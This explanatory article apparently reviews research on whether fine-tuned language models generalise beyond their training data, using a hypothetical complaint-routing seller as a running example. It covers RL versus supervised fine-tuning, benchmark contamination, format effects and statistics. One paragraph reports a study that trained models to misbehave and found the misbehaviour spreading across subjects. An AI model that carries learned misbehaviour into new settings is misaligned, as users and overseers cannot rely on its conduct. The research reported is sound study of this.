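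Each of the seller's 8,000 training examples ends with only the name of a department. If the seller also uses the fine-tuned model to write replies to customers, those replies may become curt. Tests of its routing would not reveal this, so the seller would have to check the replies too. Yet a single training example that routes a complaint about burnt bread to the safety department may not teach the model to send a complaint about a charred bagel there.

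## Which training choices raise scores on dissimilar inputs?

The seller could try to improve the routing model on unfamiliar complaints by choosing different training examples, varying the instructions, switching from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning (RL), or limiting how much fine-tuning changes the model. Researchers have tested all of these methods, but few measured similarity with embeddings. In most tests, the dissimilar inputs come from another dataset, follow a changed rule or are harder than the training data, so a method that helps in one test may not help in another.

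### Choosing harder examples

Fine-tuning can make a model worse on other datasets for the same task. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned commercial models on 10,000 sentence pairs from SNLI to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. Their dissimilar inputs were sentence pairs from other datasets. They called a dataset challenging if their baseline version of GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it. The table gives accuracy in percent. For the scores before fine-tuning, the prompt included a few examples.

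| Model | SNLI | Challenging datasets | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, before fine-tuning | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, after | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, before fine-tuning | 82.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, after | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |

Stacey and colleagues then tried to reduce the damage by replacing up to 500 training examples per label, keeping the total at 10,000. Their best selection method picked the examples on which the fine-tuned model was least certain, spreading its probability most evenly over the three labels. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the challenging datasets from 59.6% to 61.1%, a gain that was statistically significant with twenty training runs but not with five. Accuracy rose by 7.5 points on COPA-NLI, one of the six challenging datasets, but by an average of only about 0.2 points on the other five.

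Picking training examples that the model got wrong didn't help, probably because many of them had bad labels. When Stacey and colleagues checked 50 examples from each method, they disagreed with the label for 54% of the misclassified examples and 24% of the uncertain ones, compared with 4% of the original data.

The models also wrote new training examples. Training on short, simple ones raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 3.7 points on the other datasets but lowered it by 0.8 on the challenging ones. Longer examples, in which the answer depended on several parts of a four-sentence passage, raised it by 2.6 points on the other datasets and 1.3 on the challenging ones. The longer examples also helped Gemini on both groups but made a third model, Command R, worse on the challenging datasets. Matching the subject matter of a test set made little difference. Examples written for the genres of one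 test set gave 87.8% on it, and examples on other subjects gave 87.9%, although an older model had written the text of the matching ones.

None of these methods brought scores on the challenging datasets back to where they were before fine-tuning. The best fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini still scored almost 4 points below the original model, and the best version of Gemini scored 8 points below its original. If the seller cares mainly about difficult, unfamiliar complaints, the original model with a good prompt may be the better choice.

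### How the best difficulty depends on the amount of data

*Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* found that no level of difficulty is best for every training set. Its dissimilar inputs are maths problems harder than those in training, and it measures difficulty by the length of the worked solution. Length is generally an unreliable measure of difficulty, but in this collection a larger model solved fewer of the problems with long solutions.

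On one collection of maths problems, training on the middle third by difficulty gave 68.3% on a standard test, compared with 61.1% for the easiest third and 61.7% for the hardest. On another collection, the easiest third was best. The researchers then varied both difficulty and the number of examples, using 1,000 to 128,000 examples at each difficulty level. With few examples, fairly easy problems worked best. The best difficulty rose as the number of examples grew, and was also higher for stronger base models.

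They explain this with an upper limit on the average loss on test data:

test loss ≤ training loss + C · √((KL + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 · ln n + 8) / (2n − 1)) + C · TV

- n is the number of training examples, C is the largest possible loss, and δ is again the chance that the limit fails.
- KL is the divergence between the model's possible parameters after and before fine-tuning. It is large when the model has to change a lot.
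- TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to any one event. If 10% of the seller's training complaints are hard and 50% of the test complaints are, and they don't differ in any other way, TV is 0.4.

Quadrupling n roughly halves the square-root term if KL stays the same, but it doesn't change TV. The main risk with little data is that the model fails to learn the hard examples properly, while with plenty of data the mismatch between easy training examples and hard test items matters more. As the paper acknowledges, the formula doesn't prove that harder examples increase KL, so this explanation is an interpretation of the experimental results, not a derivation of them.

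### Reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning

In the much-discussed paper *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning. They gave an 11-billion-parameter model that handles text and images some supervised fine-tuning, then continued with either RL or more supervised fine-tuning, using the same amount of computation for each.

The two tasks were a card game in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and finding a route through city streets. Dissimilar inputs differed from the training data in a rule or in appearance. For example, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

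| Task and change | Start | After RL | After more supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values for face cards | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images, new values for face cards | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation in text, "left" and "right" instead of compass directions | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation with images, the same change | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as images, red suits instead of black | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
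| Navigation with images, cities around the world instead of New York | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

The figures are percentages of successful attempts, except in the two rows with new directions, which show percentages of correct steps. RL raised scores and supervised fine-tuning lowered them in every case.

The RL gains depended partly on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from an automatic checker. In the text version of the card game, RL raised the score under the new rule by 6.0 points when the model had ten attempts, but by only 0.5 when it had one. RL also needed some supervised fine-tuning first, because the original model's rambling answers produced no usable reward. But RL couldn't restore the performance of a model that had already had too much supervised fine-tuning.

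### Varying the instructions

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue that the supervised models failed because their instructions never changed during training. If every prompt contains the same rule, a model can get every training example right without using it. Suppose all 8,000 of the seller's training prompts list the departments as "defects, safety, delivery, billing". If the seller later changes "safety" to "hazards" in the prompt, the model may keep answering "safety".

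Lin and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In training, the moves in Sokoban were "up", "down", "left" and "right". In one test, the instructions renamed them 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning solved none of the puzzles. When they kept the new instructions but scored the answers by the old names, Qwen's success rate rose to 93%, so it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the new names.

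The remedy was to rename the moves with random words in every training example. These are Qwen's success rates in percent, with "worked reasoning" meaning that the training answers included the steps leading to them:

| Training | Original instructions | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid, two boxes | Renamed, but scored by the old names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, fixed names | 98 | 0 | 19 | 93 |
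| Answers only, varied names | 91 | 89 | 9 | 0 |
| Worked reasoning, fixed names | 100 | 80 | 28 | 3 |
| Worked reasoning, varied names | 100 | 98 | 40 | 0 |
| RL after brief supervised fine-tuning | 90 | 69 | 10 | 0 |

Training on varied names solved the problem with renamed moves but didn't help with harder puzzles. Worked reasoning helped with both, and combining it with varied names worked best. Similarly, in the card game, varying the values of the face cards raised Qwen's success from 23% to 71% when they counted as 5, but only from 7% to 9% when they counted as 12, a larger number than any in the original training data. With worked reasoning as well, it reached 90%.

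A similarity score would probably have missed the failure with renamed moves, since the new prompts differ from the training prompts by only a few words.

The comparison with RL is less conclusive. The supervised models learned from worked reasoning generated by Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues had trained on each task with RL. The RL version of Llama was also a weak baseline in Sokoban, solving only 43% of puzzles of the kind it had trained on. For each method, Lin and colleagues reported scores from the training checkpoint with the best average over tests that included the altered ones, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high.

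### Leaving out the hardest examples

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, offer another explanation, which is that RL in effect chooses its own training examples. In the common method they studied, called GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and each answer gets a score relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

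Suppose a model routes one complaint eight times, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If six answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns almost nothing from that complaint. With GRPO, a model therefore learns mostly from examples of medium difficulty, whereas with supervised fine-tuning it learns from all of them.

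To test the idea, Lu and colleagues removed examples from the supervised training data according to how many of eight answers the model got right. They used models that process images and text, with two tasks: naming the object in a photograph and locating an object from a description. The dissimilar inputs came from other datasets, including artistic renditions of the objects and photographs that earlier models tended to get wrong. These are accuracies for the 7-billion-parameter model:

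| Training | Photographs like the training data | Average of four dissimilar test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.3% | 59.1% |
| Supervised, all examples | 93.7% | 57.6% |
| RL | 90.8% | 59.5% |
| Supervised, medium examples only | 92.2% | 60.4% |
| Supervised, easy and medium examples | 91.4% | 61.1% |

(The paper prints 62.1% for the last average, but its four scores average 61.1%.)

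Leaving out the hard examples, which made up only 13.5% of the data, turned a 1.5-point loss on the dissimilar tests into a 2-point gain. RL barely improved on the starting model, so its advantage here was mostly that it lowered scores less.

Choosing the right examples can therefore make supervised fine-tuning as good as RL on these tests, but that doesn't prove RL does well for the same reason. GRPO learns almost nothing from easy examples, yet adding them gave the best supervised result. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues updated all the parameters of the 3-billion-parameter model instead of adding small trainable weights to it. Supervised fine-tuning on only the medium-difficulty examples, rather than all of them, raised the score on artistic renditions from 35.0% to 45.0%, which closed about two-thirds of the gap to RL's 50.6%.

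This seems to conflict with the advice to train on harder examples because the two studies define "hard" differently. In Stacey and colleagues' study, the examples that helped were those the model was undecided about, and Lu and colleagues would probably have counted many of them as medium. Lu and colleagues' hard examples are those the model gets wrong every time, and some of these are likely to be mislabelled, as some of the misclassified sentence pairs were. The seller might therefore have a clerk check the complaints that the base model always misroutes before deciding whether to train on them.

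### When the whole domain is new

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from RL in a stricter test, reported in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 40,000 planning problems from ten domains, such as loading ferries and parking cars. The model had to write a sequence of actions that reached a goal, and a program checked whether the plan worked. The dissimilar inputs were problems from two domains absent from training. Each domain had its own actions and rules, which the prompt described.

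After supervised fine-tuning, the model wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from the ten training domains and for none of the 500 problems from the other two domains. Another version, trained with one round of supervised fine-tuning and then RL with the checking program supplying the reward, scored 78.1% and 0% on the same two sets. In the new domains, the plans mostly used the actions correctly but looped or wandered without reaching the goal.

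Belcamino and colleagues also tried a method similar to Lin and colleagues' varied names, replacing all action and object names with arbitrary symbols chosen afresh for each problem. The success rate fell to 71.4% in the training domains and stayed at 0% in the new ones. Varying the names can teach a model to read the names it is given, but that isn't enough for it to plan in a new domain. The model was small, the test included only two new domains, and we can't tell from scores of 0% whether one method came closer to success than another.

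Other comparisons of RL and supervised fine-tuning also disagree. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), a study of legal translation in which RL consistently did better, lists several others with the same result, including a gain of 8 points on unfamiliar medical questions. But *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning generalised as well as RL when it had enough data from a suitable source. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the experiments differ in important ways. Chu and colleagues, for instance, trained without long worked reasoning, and many other comparisons measure whether a model keeps its old abilities rather than whether it gains new ones. The two methods are also usually combined. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that some methods seemed to beat supervised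 fine-tuning followed by RL only because of bugs in the training software, and that this sequence did best once the bugs were fixed.

### Training with examples in the prompt

If the seller expects new kinds of complaint, they could have clerks label a few and add these to the model's prompt as examples. Ordinary fine-tuning often makes a model worse at using such examples. One response is to include labelled examples in the training prompts too. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose them.

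They are unusual in plotting performance directly against a similarity score. The score is the similarity between a test input and the closest example in its prompt, rather than the closest example in the training set. They fine-tuned four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to translate from English into four languages, and also tested them on writing database queries and on turning requests into a formal representation. Each test input appeared with several sets of examples:

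- random ones
- the most similar ones available
- one similar example among random ones
- a paraphrase of the input, with the correct answer, among random ones

The same sentence could therefore be similar to its examples in one trial and dissimilar in another. This largely avoids the usual problem that dissimilar inputs may also be harder.

In translation, models trained with random examples scored about the same at every level of similarity. They had learned to ignore the prompt's examples, and on high-similarity inputs they did worse than models with ordinary fine-tuning. Models trained with the most similar examples improved as similarity rose, but in most settings they did poorly when the prompt contained nothing similar. They were also more likely to copy an answer from the prompt, whether or not it was relevant.

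Training on a mixture of prompts worked well across the whole range. Some prompts had random examples, some had the examples most similar to the input, and some had one similar example among random ones. A fraction of the prompts also contained a paraphrase of the input with its correct answer. The model had to rely on its own knowledge in some cases and on the examples in others, so training encouraged it to distinguish the two. The results changed little when Malu and colleagues varied the proportions between 0.1 and 0.5.

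The high-similarity results include prompts that contain a paraphrase and its correct answer, so they partly measure whether the model can recognise and reuse an answer in the prompt. The low-similarity results are more relevant to the seller's unfamiliar complaints. On those inputs, the mixture was competitive with the other methods, but its clearest advantage over training with similar examples alone was on inputs with a close match. Malu and colleagues did not test classification, which is what the routing model does.

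### Protecting what the model already knows

An older explanation of poor results on dissimilar inputs is that fine-tuning damages useful features from pretraining. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, with linear probing, which trains only a new final layer, as ways of adapting image models to a new task. The dissimilar inputs came from ten standard tests in which the images differ from the training images, for example sketches instead of photographs.

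| Method | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy on dissimilar data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85% | 59% |

To see how the damage can happen, suppose a model scores how urgent a complaint is. Its pretrained part computes a feature, 1 × (appliance words) + 1 × (money words), and a new final layer multiplies this feature by v, which starts at 0. The correct score adds 2 for each appliance or money word, but the training complaints contain only appliance words.

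Linear probing learns v = 2, which is right for both appliance words and money words. Full fine-tuning changes v and the feature together. In the limit of very small steps, it stops at v ≈ 1.25 with a weight of about 1.6 on appliance words. Their product is 2, so the training complaints get the right scores. No training complaint contained money words, so the weight on those words is still 1, and a complaint about money gets only 1.25 per word instead of 2.

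Kumar and colleagues propose linear probing first and then full fine-tuning. In the example, v is already 2 when full fine-tuning starts, so nothing needs to change. In their experiments, this raised accuracy over full fine-tuning alone by 1 point on familiar data and 10 points on dissimilar data. Linear probing had no advantage over full fine-tuning when the pretrained features were poor or the new data was very close to the old.

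The explanation fits some language models better than others. A classifier built on BERT usually gets a new, random final layer, as in the example. A model that answers by writing the word "defects" already has a trained output layer, so it largely avoids this cause of distortion. This may partly explain why Malladi and colleagues' kernel formula worked better when the task was phrased as filling in a blank.

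Researchers still use the two-step method. *FACT* (2026) combines it with a small extra model for cases with few labelled examples, and considers replacing full fine-tuning with small added weights. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that limiting the update in this way can raise accuracy substantially. When they trained their 7-billion-parameter model on all the examples, accuracy on artistic renditions was 49.6% with small added weights and 28.4% with full fine-tuning.

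For models that generate text, more recent explanations concern the training objective and how far the model drifts from the base model. Lin and colleagues cite two studies in which RL left models closer to the base model than supervised fine-tuning did. Constraining their own supervised models to stay close to the base model helped with renamed instructions, but less than varying the names did.

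*LP-SFT* (2026) attributes much of the lost ability to supervised fine-tuning rewarding only the exact word in the training answer. If a reply to a customer could begin with "Sorry" or "Apologies", and the training example has "Sorry", training makes "Apologies" less likely even though it is just as good. The paper's method keeps the base model's relative preferences among plausible alternatives. It reports gains on general instructions, code and maths, and on a 72-billion-parameter model. The seller's routing model has only one right answer for most complaints, so it would probably benefit less than a model that also writes the replies.

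## What does a gain on a low-similarity split show?

Suppose the seller takes the 200 test complaints most like the training data and the 200 least like it, and runs both the base model and the fine-tuned model on them:

| Test complaints | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 most similar | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| 200 least similar | 40% | 52% | 12 points |

Fine-tuning can make a model better at complaints that are far from its training data without teaching it to generalise out of distribution. The gain in the bottom row would therefore not be enough evidence if the seller argued that the model had learned to do so.

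### How certain the gain is

Each of these percentages has a standard error of about 3.5 points (2.8 for the 80%). The standard error of a gain combines those of its two scores:

SE(gain) = √(SE_base² + SE_fine-tuned²)

For the least similar complaints this comes to about 4.9 points, so the 12-point gain has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gain, but its true size could be anywhere from 2 to 22 points.

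This formula treats the two scores as if they came from different complaints. Both models answered the same 200, which allows a more precise calculation. If fine-tuning turned a wrong answers into right ones and b right answers into wrong ones, out of n complaints, then

SE(gain) = √(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n

With 34 new right answers and 10 new wrong ones, the gain is still 12 points, but its margin of error shrinks to about 6 points. Spiesberger and colleagues paired some of their results by item to get this smaller margin, since some problems are easy or hard for every model. Neither margin accounts for random variation between training runs.

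The gain was 18 points larger on the most similar complaints, with a margin of error of about 13 points even without pairing, so fine-tuning almost certainly helped less on the dissimilar ones. But comparing gains can mislead when the base scores are very different. If the base model had already scored 90% on the most similar complaints, its gain there could not have exceeded 10 points, and a larger gain on the least similar ones might have reflected only the extra room for improvement.

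### Far from the fine-tuning data only

A different similarity score might have picked different complaints. These 200 are unlike the seller's training data, but they may resemble text from pretraining. The base model may already have been able to route many of them and lacked only training on this task.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tested how much of a gain such practice can explain. By published scores, models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat it on mathematical reasoning by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel gave every model, including the base model, the same short course of reinforcement learning. The models trained first on a single labelled problem and then on the test questions without the answers, where training rewarded each model for giving its own most common answer. Afterwards the gap had almost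 disappeared. The clearest exception, a model trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. But by the time the base model caught up, it had also gone through reinforcement learning, so the safer conclusion from the experiment is that it needed very little outside information to do so.

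The 200 least similar complaints came through the same inbox as the training data, and the same clerks labelled them by the same rule. Suppose customers write through four web forms, each of which adds its own subject line, and that line is almost enough to identify the right department. A model that learns to use subject lines will get better at routing even the least similar complaints, including the kettle poem. It would lose that gain once the seller redesigned the forms and changed the subject lines.

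Essays by language learners contain a shortcut of this kind. Examiners often set different topics at different levels, so a classifier can guess a writer's level from the topic. To expose this, *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) held out whole collections of essays, and classifiers built on language models' embeddings failed on them. Holding out only the least similar essays within one collection would have preserved the link between topic and level.

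Test items ranked by similarity to the training data differ mostly in subject and wording, and fine-tuned behaviour may carry over across those differences more easily than across others. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) fine-tuned three models to misbehave on one kind of task in one subject, then tested them on other tasks and subjects. Much of the misbehaviour carried over to new subjects within the same task, but it weakened sharply when the task changed.

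Testing on new tasks and prompt templates, as well as new examples, can also change which training methods look good. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) used one test set with new examples of familiar tasks in familiar templates, and another with new tasks and templates. Two of the training methods performed similarly on the first set, but one was markedly less stable than the other on the second.

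### Better answers or better formatting

The seller's program marks an answer right only if the model writes the name of the correct department. Before fine-tuning, the model might write "the team that deals with dangerous products" instead of "safety" and be marked wrong. In the example, the fine-tuned model got 104 of the least similar complaints right and the base model got 80, a gain of 12 points. If the base model had also described the right department in other words for 20 more complaints, better routing would account for only 2 of those points. The other 10 would come from learning the expected format, which is the same however unusual the complaint is.

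Such an effect can account for most of a reported gain. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, studied four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, each pair a base model and a version of it trained by RL, mostly on mathematics. The test questions were multiple-choice and mostly about other subjects. Lyu scored the same outputs twice, first with answer-reading programs taken from public code and then with a program that accepted a clearly stated answer anywhere in the text. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 points with Lyu's.

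The difference arose because most of the public programs looked for the final answer first, or only, inside a LaTeX box. Among outputs in which Lyu's program could find an answer, 27% of the base models' outputs contained such a box, compared with 58% of the RL models'. Across all comparisons with a clear gain, 82% of the gain was in format. The share was still 79% when the prompt asked for a box, and 77% when other language models read the answers instead of Lyu's program. However, a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained in another way showed almost no gain in format, so the 82% figure does not apply to all models.

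*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) similarly found that training on GSM8K's school maths problems raised accuracy on the harder MATH-500 by 13 points under strict marking but by only 3 under lenient marking.

The answer format can hide a gain as well as create one. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), all 12 fine-tuned versions of a model seemed worse than the original at commonsense questions, by 3.0 points. When the researchers asked the same 300 questions again but requested only a letter, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points, and they withdrew the claim. But the letter-only prompt didn't suit every test. On logic questions, it lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

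Researchers can also test the format explanation by varying the base model. *How2Everything* (2026), which trained models to write how-to instructions, applied the same fine-tuning to versions of Olmo 3 from different points in pretraining. The gain from RL rose from 3.6 points for the version 10% of the way through pretraining to 20.3 points for the fully pretrained one. If RL had taught only a format, the early version should have gained about as much as the later one.

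### What the gain rules out

A gain on the least similar complaints counts against the explanation that the fine-tuned model improved only by reproducing answers from similar training examples. That explanation is a serious possibility in other settings. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* added copies of the MATH test set to the pretraining data of small models and attributed their higher scores to superficial memorisation.

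The seller can check this with a baseline that copies the label of the nearest training complaint. If that baseline is right on only 35% of the 200 least similar complaints, copying can't explain the fine-tuned model's 52%. But this check might not reveal the influence of semantic duplicates, which can be worded very differently from the test item.

Spiesberger and colleagues found many of these in the Olmo 3 data. For example, one test problem is to write a function that returns "true" if two lists share an element. A training problem is to write a program that lists all the elements two lists share, and anyone who can do that can solve the test problem.

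Spiesberger and colleagues searched for duplicates of four benchmarks: MBPP (simple Python problems), CodeForces (competitive programming), MuSR (murder mysteries for the model to solve) and ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles). For MBPP and CodeForces, they took candidates from the 0.1% of training texts with the highest cosine similarity to each test problem. A language model judged a sample of up to 100 candidates per problem from each of five training datasets, and a stronger model rechecked the pairs that the first one flagged. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the CodeForces problems. Standard methods of removing test problems from training data mainly look for shared strings of text. All the methods they tried, combined, would have removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and under 1% of the MBPP duplicates.

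The share of pairs that were true duplicates was under 1% at cosines below about 0.35, rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60–85% above 0.8. These cutoffs apply only to that study's embedding model, but they support using low-similarity splits to exclude duplicates. The exclusion isn't complete, because a test item has so many distant neighbours that even a rate well below 1% can leave a few duplicates among them. In 63% of the CodeForces duplicates, the two problem statements differed and only the underlying algorithm was the same.

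### Gains that stay within one benchmark

Training on duplicates of some benchmark items may raise a model's score on the benchmark's other items, even when the training data contains no duplicates of those. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on material made from half of a benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a control benchmark, an independently built test of a related ability. If scores rise on the unseen half but not on the control, they call the result *shallow generalisation*.

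The semantic duplicates in this experiment were synthetic. Each MuSR mystery was generated from a tree of facts and inferences, so Spiesberger and colleagues could write new stories from the same tree, or change branches that didn't affect the answer. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced colours with shapes. For MBPP, they had a model write new descriptions and solutions. For comparison, they also trained on the real, non-duplicate training texts most similar to the test items.

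The table gives accuracy in percent. Ranges cover several versions of the same kind of training data.

| Benchmark and training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** (control: TrueDetective) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| Merely similar texts | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
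| **ZebraLogic** (control: ARC-Challenge) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
| Merely similar texts | – | 22.9 | – |
| **MBPP** (control: HumanEval) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Merely similar texts | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

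On MuSR, accuracy rose by 20 points or more on mysteries the model had never seen, about as much as on mysteries it had seen, while the control stayed flat. The model must have learned something that applies to MuSR mysteries in general. Part of what it learned probably came from the worked solutions in the training data, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. When a weaker model wrote them, accuracy was about 82% instead of 86–87%.

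Spiesberger and colleagues point out that the flat control is weak evidence. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would give about 24%, so those mysteries may have been too hard for any improvement to show. The control for ZebraLogic uses science questions rather than logic puzzles. Olmo 3's original training data also contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, so the model had already been trained on many of the "unseen" puzzles.

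Merely similar texts produced no comparable gain on any benchmark. The MuSR result may be weak evidence, because the most similar training text had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, and Spiesberger and colleagues found nothing resembling a MuSR mystery in the training data. MBPP is a better test, since its programming problems had many close neighbours there.

MBPP is also the exception to shallow generalisation. Accuracy on HumanEval, another set of Python problems, rose from 55.3% to 67.0% after training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems. The margin of error on that 11.7-point gain is about 10.5 points, so the gain may be real but much smaller. The 7.2-point gain on the unseen half of MBPP is within its margin of error of about 9 points. HumanEval resembles MBPP more closely than any other control resembles its main benchmark, so this case might show what transfer looks like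 with a good control.

In a final experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues used a more realistic amount of duplication. They estimated from MBPP that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate a given test problem. They then fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, replacing 500 of them with four duplicates of each of the 125 MuSR mysteries in the seen half. These are the accuracies on the unseen half after ten passes through the data:

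| Base model | Before | Ordinary examples only | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

All three models scored 10 or 11 points higher when trained on semantic duplicates than when trained on ordinary examples. For Olmo 3, about half of that difference arose because the model trained on ordinary examples got worse in the second half of training. The study as a whole is also limited because its search left out most of the pretraining data and its fine-tuning experiments trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole model.

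Spiesberger and colleagues did not divide the unseen mysteries by similarity, but even the least similar would come from the same generator and have the same kind of plot and question. If a model has learned how MuSR mysteries work, its score on a low-similarity split of MuSR will probably rise as well.

### Better scores on facts the model never learned

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FICTIONALQA*, provide an even clearer case, because the model should have been unable to answer questions about events left out of its training data. They had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write about them in the style of news articles, blog posts and other documents. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the documents for two-thirds of the events, mixed with ordinary web text, and tested it on multiple-choice questions about all 100 events.

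Accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.3% on questions about events in the training documents, and from 30.5% to 43.4% on questions about events the model had never read about. The gains of 13.4 and 12.9 points differ by far less than the margin of error of about 5 points. Training on web text alone gave no such improvement.

The training documents didn't mention the "Waterfall Whisper phenomenon", which GPT-4o had made up, so the model couldn't have learned who discovered it. But the options were "Thomas Bright", "tie", "Western and Eastern" and "acoustic engineering and psychological principles", so a model could answer correctly by learning only that a "who" question calls for a name. "Western and Eastern" was an option in about a third of the questions, and the untrained model often chose it. Learning to avoid that option accounts for 54 of the 183 new correct answers about unseen events.

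Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the model learned mostly general patterns in the documents rather than separate facts, though they couldn't identify all the patterns. Word overlap between the training documents and the unseen ones did not explain which questions the model began to answer correctly.

### When training on the test set makes no difference

Chen and colleagues question the value of unseen items from another direction. As their MATH result showed, RL on the test problems themselves need not beat RL on the ordinary training problems. They define the relative difference as the oracle performance gap:

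gap = (accuracy after training on the test set − accuracy after training on the training set) / accuracy after training on the test set

The gap was close to zero on all four of their main benchmarks. These are the accuracies of the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Benchmark | Before RL | RL on the training set | RL on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
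| GSM8K (school maths) | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| DeepScaler (maths from several sources) | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| HeadQA (medical exam questions) | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

The gap was also small for a Llama model, another RL method and three more benchmarks. Chen and colleagues argue that if seeing the test problems gives no advantage, doing well on unseen problems is no longer good evidence of generalisation.

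The zero gap may reflect how little the model memorises during RL as much as how similar the two sets of problems are. In RL, the model receives only a signal of whether each of its answers was right, which is very little information to memorise. Supervised fine-tuning did benefit from training on the MATH test problems. Under either explanation, the gains on the test sets can't be due mainly to copying, and they don't establish that the model can handle a different kind of problem.

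Chen and colleagues also changed the rules of MATH problems, for example by stating that addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division. The RL-trained model solved 41.2% of the altered problems, compared with 74.8% of ordinary ones, and it often applied the usual rule despite the instructions. They don't report the original model's score on the altered problems, so we can't tell whether RL made this weakness better or worse. But a test would miss this weakness if every item followed the same rule as the training data.

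### Adding a control to the seller's test

The seller could build a control from 200 complaints that shoppers posted about other shops on a review site. Clerks who did none of the original labelling would assign each complaint to one of the four departments. Suppose the base model gets 45% of these right and the fine-tuned model gets 46%.

If the scores are treated as independent, the 1-point gain has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true change could be anywhere from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 11. The gain was 11 points larger on the least similar complaints than on the control, but that difference has a margin of about 14 points, so the seller can't yet say that fine-tuning helped less on the control.

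Pairing the answers may settle it. If the model gained 16 right answers on the control and lost 14, the margin on its gain falls to about 5 points. Combined with the earlier paired result for the least similar complaints, this puts the margin on the 11-point difference between the two gains at about 8 points. The results would then fit shallow generalisation, in which fine-tuning helped with unusual complaints from the seller's own inbox and any benefit on outside complaints was probably no more than 6 or 7 points. Testing 700 control complaints would reduce the margin on the control's gain to just under 3 points if the share of changed answers stayed the same.

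Whether this matters depends on what the seller needs. If next year's complaints come through the same inbox under the same rule, a gain confined to them is still useful. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a similar objection to their own work, that developers may simply bring every common task into the training distribution. They accept that such models could be useful, but argue that developers should then say they are doing this.

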